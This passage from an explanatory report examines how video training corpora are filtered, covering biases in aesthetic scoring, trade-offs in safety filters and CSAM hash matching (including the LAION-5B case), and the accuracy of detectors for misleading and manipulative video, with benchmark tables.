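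The predictor never reads captions, so it must be responding to the kinds of picture that go with the words. One clue is that the 25 most common websites supplied 52% of images above the cutoff, compared with 36% of the whole collection, and they included several where artists and photographers show or sell their work. Women may simply be a more common subject on such sites. The audit also can't show the full effect of aesthetic filtering, because LAION had already left out every image that scored below 4.5.

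The museum results are more dramatic. Only 177 of the museum's images reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints.

| Museum department | Images | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
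| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards western taste, but note that the predictor may also favour flat, figurative art over objects. The table suggests that the type of object matters a great deal, because Greek and Roman art has the lowest median of any department despite being as central to the western tradition as anything in the museum. Style also has a strong effect in the WikiArt results, even among mostly western artists. Of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic views of Paris streets, 208 passed, compared with one of 762 by Picasso.

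The researchers traced these tastes to the predictor's training data. About 60% of its 428,632 training images were photographs from an English-language contest site, with around 210 ratings each. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, of whom the 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings. The remaining 6% came from a set that 18 volunteers had rated to help the predictor judge text in images. The contest voters judged how well a photograph suited a theme, such as skyscapes, but the predictor was trained on their votes as if they were general scores. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone and said he weighted the three sets equally because the results suited his own taste.

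None of this training data was video. *ContentV* notes that the predictor strongly favours high colour contrast and that video frames are smoother than photographs. ContentV's developers trained a replacement on video. Motif's developers used a different aesthetic model, so the audit's findings may not apply to it.

### A preference for fidelity

A second audit seems to contradict the first. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, took photographs of 210 real faces and made the skin lighter or darker in small steps, without changing the other pixels. The LAION predictor gave the original photographs close to the highest scores, and changes in either direction lowered the score. A simple preference for light skin would have raised scores as the skin became lighter. Changing the brightness of everything except the skin had a similar effect, so the penalty was not specific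 to skin. Blurring the picture lowered the score about six times as much.

On real photographs, a slight preference for lighter skin remained, at 0.032 on Xu's measure of asymmetry. On faces made by an image generator, the same measure was 0.211 in the opposite direction, so an audit that used only generated faces would have reported a strong preference for darker skin. Three reward models, which are trained on people's choices between images, gave mixed results in the same tests.

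The two audits measure different things, so they don't conflict. Taylor and colleagues counted which existing images passed a cutoff, while Xu measured how changing one property of an image affected its score. Xu states that the experiment neither supports nor disputes the findings about captions that mention women, men or LGBTQ+ people. The title of Xu's audit overstates what the experiment can show. Because the experiment compares a person's photograph with a darkened version of it, it can't show whether unaltered pictures of lighter-skinned people score higher on average.

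A preference for fidelity can also produce an unequal corpus by itself. If people in one region film with older phones and upload over slow connections, a heavy penalty for blur lowers the pass rate for their footage, even though the score does not depend on who filmed it. This is an inference, since both audits used still images. Training a new predictor on ratings from a wider range of people might not reduce the penalty for blur, so setting separate cutoffs for different sources might work better. *AlayaWorld* describes calibrating its filters to preserve the motion typical of each source, and a developer could treat sharpness the same way.

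### Whether heavy filtering pays

One comparison suggests that developers could filter far less, and so keep more variety, without making models worse. Hochlehnert and colleagues trained a video-text matching model on 10 million clips from LAION-BVD, after removing only very short or very long videos and clips with almost no motion. The model averaged 62.3 on a set of standard tests, compared with 60.2 for one trained on 10 million heavily filtered clips from InternVid, an earlier YouTube dataset.

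The difference of 2.1 points is weak evidence against filtering, because the sources and captions also differed. The gap in published scores was about 0.5 points on recognizing actions and 3.5 points on matching videos with descriptions, where caption quality should matter most. This suggests that captions played a large part. Both scores also come from averaging the trained model with the one it started from, and Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned the proportions for their own model but used a fixed half-and-half mix for InternVid.

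Filtering seems to have helped a great deal within InternVid. In the dataset developers' results, which Hochlehnert and colleagues reproduce, a model trained on 10 million clips without the extra filter recognized 56.7% of actions in a standard test, while one trained on 10 million filtered clips recognized 64.8%. Training on 50 million clips without the filter raised the score only to 57.2%.

*VidaForge* reports a better-controlled experiment. The researchers trained two models from scratch: a small version of Wan, and V-JEPA 2, which learns about video by predicting features of hidden parts. Every run used about 580,000 training examples, either all the available clips once or half as many clips twice.

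| Training clips | Video generation (score out of 100) | Action recognition (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| All clips, once | 60.6 | 16.3% |
| Selected clips, twice | 59.7 | 15.7% |
| Random half, twice | 59.5 | 15.3% |
| Rejected clips, twice | 59.4 | 15.1% |

Filtered clips worked slightly better than a random half of the same size, although for video generation the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Training on the full set beat training on the filtered clips in all three runs of each model. The full set also produced videos with the highest average aesthetic quality, even though it included all the clips that the filters had rejected.

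The training runs were short, and the generator could not yet produce coherent video consistently. The full set also had the advantage of never repeating a clip. A developer with billions of clips can discard most of them without having to repeat any, so the result applies more to small corpora than to Wan's.

Filtering can also keep a model from learning a skill. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares versions of an image generator trained with and without an additional filter. The filter lowered the score for rendering text from 0.524 to 0.118 and worsened most measures of overall quality, so the developers dropped it. It had presumably removed many pictures containing text. Wan's developers also filtered out text-heavy material. To teach their model to render text, they made hundreds of millions of images of Chinese characters on plain backgrounds and collected real pictures containing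 text. Developers notice when a model can't produce legible text because benchmarks test for it, but they are much less likely to notice when filtering leaves too few scenes of street markets or protests in the training data.

Some developers filter lightly at first and more strictly later to try to get the benefits of both approaches. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026), on image generation, describes loose thresholds early in pretraining to preserve variety and tighter ones later to improve appearance. *ALIVE* and *Motif-Video 2B* describe similar schedules. This should help a model learn to depict things that the later filters would remove. But Motif's developers write that the final stage shifts what the model generates towards the best-looking part of its training data. A model trained this way might be able to show a crowded market when a prompt asks for one, but still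 produce a tidy, well-lit street when the prompt doesn't specify how the scene should look.

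## Filters for sexual, violent and illegal material

Safety filters remove footage because of what it shows, such as sex, violence or crime, whereas quality filters select footage by how it looks. Safety filters can miss clips that are illegal to possess, and they can wrongly remove footage of a surgical technique or evidence of a war crime.

### How a safety filter works

To save computation, a typical filter starts with a cheap check:

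1. Software takes a few frames from each clip.
2. An image-recognition model turns each frame into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures.
3. A small classifier converts the embedding into a score.
4. A larger vision-language model checks the clips that passed, or only those with doubtful scores.

NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter* ("not safe for work", usually meaning sexual content) documents the second and third steps for still images. CLIP, the model behind many aesthetic scores, turns each picture into 768 numbers. A classifier of about 20 megabytes uses these numbers to score the picture from 0 to 1, and the software removes anything above 0.5 unless the developer changes the threshold. NVIDIA advises looking at a sample of scores first.

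*Motif-Video 2B* describes a two-stage filter with a different first stage. Text-detection software flags clips with logos, subtitles or watermarks. A vision-language model then processes frames from each surviving clip and produces a caption and a set of tags. Motif drops clips tagged "nsfw". The safety check adds little computation because the model already processes every clip to write the caption. But if the model fails to detect something harmful when tagging a clip, it will probably leave it out of the caption too.

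ByteDance filters material for its video generator using classifiers for pornography, explicit violence, child exploitation and explicit nudity, according to *Seedance 1.0* (2025). The paper does not list hatred, self-harm or drug use among the filtered categories.

Neither company's description of its filter includes a threshold, an error rate or the number of clips removed, so outsiders can't tell how strict the filters are. Developers of image datasets sometimes publish more. *MONET* (2026), on an open dataset of captioned images, gives no error rates either, but it describes removing 1.29 million images that were missing from an already vetted collection and another 1.19 million that at least one of three detectors had flagged. Together these made up 2.1% of the images.

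Removing an image when any detector flags it catches more harmful material, but it also removes more acceptable images. If three detectors each wrongly flagged a different 1% of acceptable images, the combined filter would lose 3% of them. False alarms also accumulate when a filter rejects a whole clip because of a single frame. If it checked 32 frames per clip and wrongly flagged one acceptable frame in 1,000, it could reject up to 3.2% of acceptable clips. The real figure would be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and false alarms would tend to cluster in the same clips.

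### When harmful clips are rare

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes on a corpus as large as LAION-BVD, which holds an estimated 1.8 billion clips. Suppose 0.1% of the clips are harmful, and the filter catches 95% of those (its recall) but wrongly removes 1% of the acceptable ones (its false-positive rate).

| | Harmful clips | Acceptable clips |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1.8 million | 1,798 million |
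| Removed | 1.71 million | 18 million |
| Kept | 90,000 | 1,780 million |

The filter has done a great deal of good, since harmful clips now make up about one in 20,000 instead of one in 1,000. But 90,000 remain, and only about 9% of what the filter removed was harmful. The general formula for that last figure, known as precision, is:

precision = pR / [pR + (1 − p)f]

Here p is the prevalence of harmful clips, R is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. For half of the removed clips to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%. Precision, the share of removed clips that are harmful, also depends heavily on the prevalence, which developers rarely know. The same filter would have a precision of 49% if one clip in 100 were harmful, but less than 1% if one in 10,000 were.

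A second model can help in two ways, depending on which clips it checks. In the table below, it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently:

| Design | Clips the second model checks | Harmful clips left | Acceptable clips lost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | None | 90,000 | 18 million | 9% |
| Second model checks the clips that passed | 1.78 billion | 4,500 | 36 million | 5% |
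| Second model checks the clips that failed, and restores those it judges acceptable | 20 million | 175,500 | 180,000 | 90% |

Motif uses the first approach, which suits a developer who mainly wants to keep harmful material out. Checking the failed clips instead saves nearly all the acceptable footage and needs about 1% as much computation, but almost doubles the number of harmful clips left. A developer could use both approaches, for example by restoring clips that look like medical footage but never those that might show child abuse. Real models also tend to make errors on the same clips, so a second check would change the results less than the table suggests.

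### Harm between the sampled frames

The 95% in this example applies only if the filter examines the harmful part of the clip. If a filter takes 32 evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video, they are 18.75 seconds apart. A harmful passage lasting three seconds has a 3 ÷ 18.75, or 16%, chance of including one of them. A classifier that recognizes 95% of harmful frames would catch only about 15% of such passages. The filter would need to take 200 frames to be sure of getting at least one from each passage.

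Cutting a video into clips before sampling frames mostly solves the problem of short passages falling between the sampled frames. For an average 11-second clip in LAION-BVD, the 32 frames that Hochlehnert and colleagues used for captioning are about a third of a second apart, so they can't miss a three-second passage. But a ten-minute video contains about 55 clips of that length, so checking 32 frames from each means checking more than 1,700 frames. Checking only one frame per clip would save computation, but would have only a 27% chance of catching the passage.

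Some developers try to choose better frames instead of more of them. Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2025) warn in *SafeWatch* that sampling frames at even intervals can miss critical moments. They trained a small network to divide a video into events that might be unsafe, and found that one frame from each event was enough for a good balance of accuracy and speed. This depends on the network detecting the event.

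Even a well-chosen frame can be ambiguous. A picture of someone lying on the ground may show an injury or a nap, and a viewer would need to see the preceding seconds to know which.

### How accurate video filters are

Chen and colleagues built SafeWatch, a vision-language model that checks videos against written policies. They trained and tested it on more than 2 million real and AI-generated videos in six categories: sexual content, abuse, violence, illegal activities, extremism and misinformation. Several AI models labeled each video by discussing it until most of them agreed, and people checked a sample from every batch. On real videos, SafeWatch averaged 72.6% accuracy across the categories, compared with 43.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It did best on sexual content, at 89.6%, and worst on illegal activities, at 64.8%.

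In *SafeLens*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) checked these labels in a random sample of the videos and found several that were wrong. Only about 6% of the collection was public. For each training video in that part, they estimated whether it made a model's answers on a separate set of videos better or worse. They removed the videos that made the answers worse, which left 48,000, or 2.4% of the original collection. The same small model learned more from this selection than from the unfiltered videos.

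Their own system, SafeLens, sends only doubtful cases to a slower check. A small classifier reads the internal numbers of a vision-language model and gives a quick answer, which stands if the classifier is at least 90% confident. Otherwise, the vision-language model receives a description of each frame and reasons through the policies before deciding. Nahin and colleagues compared several systems on AI-generated videos:

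| Correct answers | GPT-5.4 | SafeWatch | Qwen3-VL-2B, fine-tuned | SafeLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 94.0% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 92.3% |
| Abuse | 28.3% | 30.4% | 26.8% | 62.3% |
| Violence | 84.1% | 71.1% | 68.7% | 65.7% |
| Illegal activities | 52.6% | 23.1% | 51.3% | 70.5% |
| Extremism | 47.6% | 62.9% | 86.0% | 89.8% |
| Misinformation | 16.4% | 50.2% | 85.3% | 76.4% |
| Safe videos | 90.8% | 90.8% | 45.0% | 79.5% |
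| Average | 59.1% | 59.5% | 65.6% | 76.7% |

All four recognize sexual content well, which the simplest filters also target. Abuse is much harder to recognize, perhaps because it depends on how people treat one another rather than on what any single frame shows.

The table understates how much harmful footage these systems would remove, because an answer of "violence" for a video labelled "abuse" counts as wrong even though a developer would probably drop the video either way. For safe videos, every wrong answer is a false alarm. SafeLens wrongly flags about a fifth of safe videos, and at that rate it would remove some 370 million acceptable clips from LAION-BVD. The rate for ordinary web footage could be far lower, since many of the test videos came from prompts that asked for unsafe content, but it would have to be about 20 times lower to reach the 1% in the earlier example.

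Training a model to find harm can make it oversensitive, as happened with Qwen3-VL-2B, the small model on which SafeLens is built. Before fine-tuning, it recognized 95.6% of safe videos but none of those showing abuse or extremism. Afterwards, it caught most of the extremism but wrongly flagged more than half of the safe videos. The slower second check in SafeLens also increased false alarms, though by less. It raised accuracy on abuse from 52.2% to 62.3% but lowered accuracy on safe videos from 87.6% to 79.5%.

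SafeWatch scored much lower in Nahin and colleagues' test than in Chen and colleagues' own test on AI-generated videos, where it averaged 72.0%. Chen and colleagues allowed several labels per video, while Nahin and colleagues asked for one, which may explain part of the gap.

SafeLens takes an average of 1.76 seconds per video on a recent NVIDIA chip. Its quick classifier takes about 0.04 seconds, and its slower check about 5. Chen and colleagues report 3.9 seconds for SafeWatch, though probably on different hardware. At 1.76 seconds each, checking 1.8 billion clips would take 880,000 hours of processor time. Motif's entire training run used fewer than 100,000 hours, on a slightly older chip. Short clips and efficient batching would reduce the time. Checking only the 20 million clips that failed a first filter would take fewer than 10,000 hours.

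### Harmful sound

SafeWatch and SafeLens both classify a video by its frames, so neither would detect a racist speech over a picture of a sunset. Their tests wouldn't reveal this weakness. The AI models that labelled the SafeWatch videos also worked from frames, so they probably marked a video as safe if only its soundtrack was harmful.

A developer can transcribe the speech and run a text filter on the transcript, which should catch slurs and explicit threats if the transcription is accurate. But a transcript doesn't record the speaker's tone, which can determine whether "I know where you live" is a threat or a friendly remark. It also leaves out screams, gunshots and sexual sounds, and may reduce a cruel imitation of someone's accent to an ordinary sentence. These gaps matter most for models that learn directly from audio, such as Xiaomi's, because they could learn the imitation along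 with the words.

Captions of the sound may not reveal whether a clip contains harmful speech. For 10 million clips in LAION-BVD, Hochlehnert and colleagues had a model describe "the audio sounds" in ten words or fewer. A caption such as "a man speaks while music plays" would be accurate for both a cookery lesson and a call to violence.

Some newer filters take sound as input. Nahin and colleagues tested two sizes of one such filter, OmniGuard, on their benchmark, and both averaged less than 48%. This result is weak evidence about whether sound helps filters, because the benchmark's labels were based on images. A fair test would need videos that are harmful only because of their sound, and harmless videos with alarming sounds, such as footage of a horror film's sound designer at work.

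### Matching known illegal images

Developers can filter out child sexual abuse material by matching hashes, which is more precise than using a classifier. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file, and child-protection organizations keep databases of hashes from images and videos they have already identified. As the Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* explains, a company can compute the hash of each of its own files and look for a match without anyone viewing the files.

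The two main kinds of hash are cryptographic and perceptual. A cryptographic hash changes completely if the file changes at all, so it matches only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays similar after the image is resized or compressed, so developers must choose how close two hashes have to be to count as a match. That choice brings back the trade-off between missed images and false alarms.

Amazon used a loose threshold when it scanned its AI training data for child sexual abuse material in 2025. *The Work Never Stops* (2026), by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), counts 1.1 million reports from Amazon's AI services that year. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Amazon removed the material before training and said that its threshold produced "a high percentage of false positives". The number of reports is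 therefore a poor guide to how much abuse material Amazon had collected. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, nevertheless described all the reports as flagging known abuse material. NCMEC couldn't investigate them because Amazon had not recorded where the files came from. NCMEC counted just over 12,000 reports of abuse material in training data, excluding Amazon's.

Hash matching can only find images that someone has already added to a database, so it misses most newly made material and anything an AI model has just generated. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* recommends classifiers for finding these images, but because such material is rare, many of the files a classifier flags can be false alarms.

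Video is harder to match because someone can trim a known recording or place it inside a longer one. Thorn, a non-profit that builds detection tools, therefore computes a separate hash for each visually distinct scene, so a known scene should be recognizable even if the rest of the video is new. A classifier also scores each scene.

### The LAION-5B case

LAION-5B was an open dataset of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. LAION compiled the dataset and filtered it for illegal material before releasing it.

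In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION's dataset nevertheless contained links to child sexual abuse material. Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, had confirmed 1,008 live links to known or likely examples. LAION withdrew the dataset the same day and asked everyone with a copy to delete or clean it.

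Child-protection organizations in Britain and Canada then gave LAION 16.2 million hashes, and Thiel supplied several thousand more (LAION, 2024). LAION had computed hashes for its own images a year earlier for an unrelated security project, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. It found 2,236 matches, including Thiel's 1,008, and removed them.

LAION calls its count of 2,236 links an upper limit because many of them were probably already dead, but that limit applies only to images on the organizations' lists. LAION used cryptographic hashes, which would miss a resized copy of a known image and any image the organizations had never seen.

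The case also shows how much depends on the threshold. A classifier had given nearly all the matching images a score above 0.99 for being unsafe, so a rule that dropped everything above 0.95 would have excluded most of them. It would also have excluded a great many legal images. In August 2024 LAION released two cleaned versions under the name Re-LAION-5B:

| Version | Rule, in addition to removing the matches | Images removed |
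|---|---|---|
| Research | Score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the text | 65 million (1.1%) |
| Research-safe | Score above 0.45 | 176 million (3.0%) |

LAION removed tens of millions of other links along with the 2,236 matches, which also made the links to abuse material hard to find. People with an old copy could compare it with the new release and delete whatever was missing. If LAION had removed only the matches, the same comparison would have given anyone a list of links to abuse material.

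The stricter version has since become a standard for other datasets. *MONET*'s developers used its English-language part as their vetted collection, so LAION's choice of 0.45 helped determine what their dataset contains.

### Acceptable footage that filters remove

The 18 million acceptable clips in the earlier example would be concentrated in certain kinds of footage. A filter for nudity is most likely to make mistakes on footage with a lot of bare skin, such as childbirth, breastfeeding, surgery, life-drawing classes and some dance. A filter for violence is likely to flag war reporting, films about domestic abuse, self-defence lessons and stage fights.

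An overall false-positive rate can hide these losses. Suppose that 1.8 million of the acceptable clips show childbirth, breastfeeding or surgery, and the filter removes half of them, or 900,000. If the dataset is large enough, the overall rate could still be low, and a developer who checked only that figure would not know that the filter had removed half the clips of these important subjects.

Some of this removal is deliberate. The SafeWatch collection classes war scenes as a type of illegal activity and places depression in the same category as extremism. A filter that follows those labels could remove a documentary about a massacre or a patient's account of depression. Footage of war crimes is especially vulnerable because it can be removed at every stage. A platform may take it down for graphic violence, a quality filter may reject it because it is shaky, and a safety filter may reject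 it because it shows a body.

To limit such mistakes, Chen and colleagues added to the training data "hard benign" videos, which people easily recognize as safe but which might mislead a filter. Each of SafeWatch's policies also lists what to allow and what to block, so a developer could write an exception for medical teaching. In one test, the researchers marked one type of content in the policies as acceptable. SafeWatch's accuracy was 64.5%, compared with about 72% under the standard policies, so it would probably follow such an exception only some of the time.

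Text filters make similar mistakes. The simplest is a blocklist, which rejects any page containing a listed word. A list that includes "breast" will remove advice about breast cancer along with pornography. A text classifier also uses the surrounding words, so it can often tell the two apart. But when harmful pages are rare, a classifier that wrongly flags even a small share of harmless pages can still remove more harmless pages than harmful ones.

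Text filters can read every word of a page, while a video filter usually sees only a few frames. Text filters' mistakes are also easier to find, because developers can search the removed text for keywords, while most developers write captions only for video clips that have passed the filters. Motif is an exception, because its vision-language model writes the caption and the safety tag at the same time. Motif could therefore search the captions of clips tagged "nsfw" for words such as "hospital" or "museum" to find clips tagged by mistake.

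## Detecting manipulative and misleading material

Safety filters screen for things that a picture can show, such as nudity or a weapon. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, for example by frightening them into a quick decision. It is harder to detect because it may not be visible in any single picture.

Manipulation is different from falsehood. A weather forecaster who wrongly predicts sunshine has said something false but has manipulated nobody. People can also mislead others without saying anything false. *RCMN* (2026), a paper on misleading public discourse, cites research on two ways of doing this. One is to reuse a genuine picture in the wrong context, such as presenting an old photograph of a flood as today's. The other is to write an accurate news preview that omits something that would change how readers understand the story.

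Open persuasion is different again, because viewers know it is meant to change their minds and can weigh the argument, as with an election advertisement that names its sponsor and argues for a tax cut. The boundary isn't sharp, though. A charity appeal may name its sponsor and state only facts, yet set them to music that leaves viewers too upset to ask how the charity spends its money.

### Why single frames are not enough

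A classifier that scores frames one at a time can't detect music or tone of voice, or connect one shot with the next. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested video generators for "temporal" risks, where the harm emerges only when someone watches the frames in order, and found that even closed commercial models struggled with them. A frame classifier also can't take into account a false caption posted beside the video or what else the channel has published.

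Suppose a corpus contains a 50-second video in which a woman says that her knees hurt for ten years, that she started taking a herbal powder six weeks ago, and that she now runs every morning. Slow piano music plays over early shots of her limping, and a cheerful tune plays over later shots of her running. In fact the seller paid her, and she filmed everything in one afternoon. The same channel has 40 other videos in which different people tell nearly the same story about the same powder.

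| Detector | What it could pick up | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frame classifier | A woman, a kitchen, a jar, someone running | The health claim, the music, the order of the shots |
| Transcript classifier | The health claim and the product's name | The staged "before" shots and the other 40 videos |
| Model given picture, sound and source history | The same clothes before and after, the change of music, 40 near-identical scripts | Whether her knees ever hurt |

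The video would probably do well on quality filters, since it is sharp and has one clear subject. It would also pass a safety filter like ByteDance's, since it contains nothing sexual or violent. SafeWatch has a category for misinformation, but it works from frames.

The best evidence of a misleading testimonial is the pattern across the channel. A transcript classifier could reject every personal story about a health product, but a satisfied customer might use exactly the same words as a dishonest one. Checking the channel could take fairly little work, because a developer would need to do it only once per channel. But the pipeline has to record which channel each clip came from, and the check should happen before the software cuts the video up, because 11-second clips could easily put the limping and the running in separate training examples.

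Testimonials like this one also fall outside the usual tests for detectors of misleading video. *Multimodal Learning for Fake News Detection in Short Videos* (2025), like earlier benchmarks, labels a video "Ambiguous" if it consists entirely of personal stories or claims that nobody can check. The totals for the two most relevant datasets, FakeSV and FakeTT, include only real and fake videos.

### How well detectors find misleading videos

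FakeSV contains 3,624 videos from the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kuaishou, and FakeTT contains 1,991 from TikTok. Their average lengths are about 40 and 48 seconds, according to *Enhancing Fake News Video Detection via LLM-Driven Creative Process Simulation* (2025). Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Evidence Can Suffice*, compare many detectors on both:

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Accuracy on FakeSV | Accuracy on FakeTT |
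|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Frames | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| BERT | Text | 78.4% | 70.9% |
| FakingRecipe | Several kinds of evidence combined | 84.7% | 79.3% |
| SIEVE | Selected frames, on-screen text and speech, plus the video's description | 92.6% | 91.6% |

Text was more useful than video frames on both datasets. About 59% of the videos in FakeTT are fake, so a detector that called every video fake would be right that often. The frame-based detector was right 64.9% of the time, which is only a small improvement.

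Zhao and colleagues' own system, SIEVE, divides a video into as many as ten parts. One model chooses what to examine in each part, such as the on-screen text or a couple of frames, and stops when it has enough evidence. A second model then makes the decision. SIEVE examined fewer than eight pieces of evidence per video on average. A version that received all the text and 24 evenly spaced frames did slightly worse, perhaps because irrelevant material obscured the useful clues.

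One example is a video that appears to show a woman breastfeeding a cat on a plane. On-screen text describes the event, and separate on-screen text explains that it was staged in a studio. On FakeSV, SIEVE chose on-screen text more often than any other evidence. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a detector on a training corpus, because many developers discard clips with overlaid text. If the filter removes the clip with the explanation but keeps the clip with the cat, the remaining material is more misleading than the original video.

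The two test sets are small, at 542 and 299 videos. SIEVE's lead over the next-best system on FakeTT comes to about seven videos.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Manipulation to Mistrust*, built a broader test from 10,107 videos on six platforms, of which 4,122 are misleading. At least three experts labelled each video and had to agree unanimously. The researchers sorted the misleading videos into ten types and compared several existing models with their own system, FakeAgent, which also searches for outside evidence. Some of the results were:

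| Type of deception | GPT-4o recognized | FakeAgent recognized |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content | 94% | 93% |
| Exaggerated narration | 85% | 68% |
| Unrelated real clips joined into a false story | 67% | 55% |
| Altered text | 59% | 68% |
| Altered sound | 33% | 81% |
| Altered video | 16% | 46% |
| Average of all ten types | 65% | 69% |

GPT-4o received no sound in this test, which may explain its poor result on videos with altered sound. But another model without sound recognized 58% of those videos, and one with sound recognized only 28%, so receiving sound doesn't guarantee that a model uses it well. Every system had difficulty with altered video. The researchers sampled eight frames from each video, and many of the edits probably fell between those frames.

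FakeAgent's overall accuracy was 68%. That is only about nine points better than approving everything, since about 59% of the collection is genuine. Accuracy fell to 60% without sound, 61% without either the picture or the text, and 63% without outside evidence. No single source of information was enough to do much better than approving everything.

Many videos also don't fit neatly into "real" or "fake". For *DariMis* (2026), annotators labelled 9,224 YouTube videos in Dari, a language of Afghanistan, and judged 60% of them "partly true". This label covers accurate material in a misleading context, selective omission and exaggeration. The researchers searched for channels and keywords on subjects such as health, politics and conspiracy theories, so the share across all Dari videos could be much lower.

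Longer videos may mix reliable and misleading passages. *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (2026) introduces two datasets that mark when each false claim occurs. The larger has 2,355 claims in 538 videos, an average of more than four per video. A developer could use these timings to remove the affected clips and keep the rest of the video.

### New topics and platforms

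A pretraining corpus covers far more subjects than any benchmark, so a detector has to work on topics absent from its training data. Lang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Nip Rumors in the Bud*, tested whether detectors can do this by training them on one dataset and evaluating them on another with no events in common. They used FakeSV, FakeTT and FVC, the last of which is an older set of English-language YouTube videos.

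The results were much worse. FakingRecipe scored 84.7% on FakeSV after training on videos from the same dataset, but 62.5% after training on FakeTT. Another detector, ExMRD, fell from 86.9% to 50.5%, which is no better than chance. The language and platform changed along with the topics, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. The test is still relevant to web-scale corpora, which also mix languages and platforms.

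Part of the problem may be that detectors learn about particular events instead of general signs of deception. In 85.5% of the events in FakeSV, fake videos outnumber real ones by more than four to one, or the reverse. A detector that recognizes the event can often guess the right answer without finding anything misleading in the video, but this doesn't help with events outside the training data.

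Lang and colleagues' own method, RADAR, adjusts a detector as new videos arrive, without needing labels for them. When the detector is uncertain about a video, RADAR finds similar videos that the detector classified with confidence and uses them to guide the decision. This raised accuracy to 63–68%. In a more realistic test, where videos arrived roughly one event at a time, accuracy was 61–66%. That would still be far too low for a developer to rely on the detector to delete footage automatically.

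Zhao and colleagues also tested SIEVE on FakeVV, a dataset in which some of the videos have altered titles. After training only on FakeTT, SIEVE was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for GPT-5.5. Half the test titles were genuine, and the published figures imply that SIEVE wrongly flagged about a third of those. At the same rate, it would flag roughly 27 million of LAION-BVD's 80 million videos even if every title were genuine. This isn't a forecast, because the task differs from the one SIEVE learned.

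Information about the source might help on unfamiliar topics, since a channel's habits can outlast any one news event, but this is harder to test. *Mining the Social Fabric* (2025) notes that FakeSV includes comments and uploader profiles, while FakeTT lacks comments and uploaders' follower counts.

### Manipulative speech and dialogue

The same sentence can be honest or manipulative depending on what the speaker knows. For *What People Choose Not to Say*, Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 29,480 clips from films and from recordings of Werewolf, a party game in which some players must hide their roles. They labelled each clip with one of six strategies, including full disclosure, withholding, fabrication and evasion. In an 11-second clip from the 1935 film *Becky Sharp*, Becky says she has something to sell. Only someone who knows the story can tell that she is leaving out a sensitive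 detail.

A group of AI agents labeled the clips, with access to the full video and to a screenplay, literary source or record of the players' roles. Two people checked 100 of the clips using the same evidence and agreed with each other 83% of the time. Their kappa was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The tested models received only a clip of at most 12 seconds, about as long as an average clip in LAION-BVD. Before any training on this task, the best model scored 0.24 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each strategy equal weight. After training, another model reached 0.39. It became much better at recognizing evasion, but the share of withholding it caught fell from 47% to 16%. More training might improve these scores, but a short clip sometimes doesn't contain the answer, and a better classifier at the end of the pipeline can't restore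 context that an earlier step removed.

People also disagree more when they have only the conversation to go on. For *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students judged whether dialogues involving several people contained manipulation, with a kappa of 0.43. They found shaming and anger relatively easy to label but understandably had trouble with denial and feigned innocence, since a denial looks much the same whether or not the person is guilty. *MentalManip* (2024), which introduced 4,000 labelled film dialogues, calls the judgement "very subjective". Annotators for *DariMis* had a higher kappa of 0.71 when labelling the type of information in a video, perhaps because they could compare a claim with known facts.

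To study speech, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue*, had synthetic voices read dialogues from the MentalManip dataset. They then asked Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts audio, whether each recording contained manipulation:

| | Recordings | Flagged as manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 250 | 87 (35%) |
| Not manipulative | 90 | 16 (18%) |

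The model classified 47% of the recordings correctly, compared with about 72 to 77% for earlier models given the text. Some of this gap may come from using different models. If one recording in 100 were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, the earlier formula would give a precision of just under 2%, so about 98% of what the filter removed would be acceptable.

The model seems to have relied heavily on how people sounded. It labelled about 79% of the manipulative recordings it caught as "intimidation" or "persuasion or seduction", although the dataset also has many examples of accusation, shaming and rationalization. Two other audio models often flagged harmless conversations because someone sounded agitated, and they performed so badly in early trials that the researchers dropped them. A filter with this fault would remove heated arguments and keep manipulation spoken in a calm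 voice.

Synthetic voices let researchers compare the same words in text and sound, but they may not reproduce the pauses and changes of tone that a real manipulator would use. Human annotators also agreed less on the recordings than on the text, so the sound may have confused them instead of giving them useful evidence. The labels also conflict with the researchers' definition of mental manipulation as covert, because the tactics include intimidation and displays of anger, which are usually obvious to everyone present.

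### Hidden advertising, children's videos and AI-generated footage

Even a good detector is of limited use to a developer who doesn't know how common manipulative and misleading material is. Several measurements seem relevant but measure something else.

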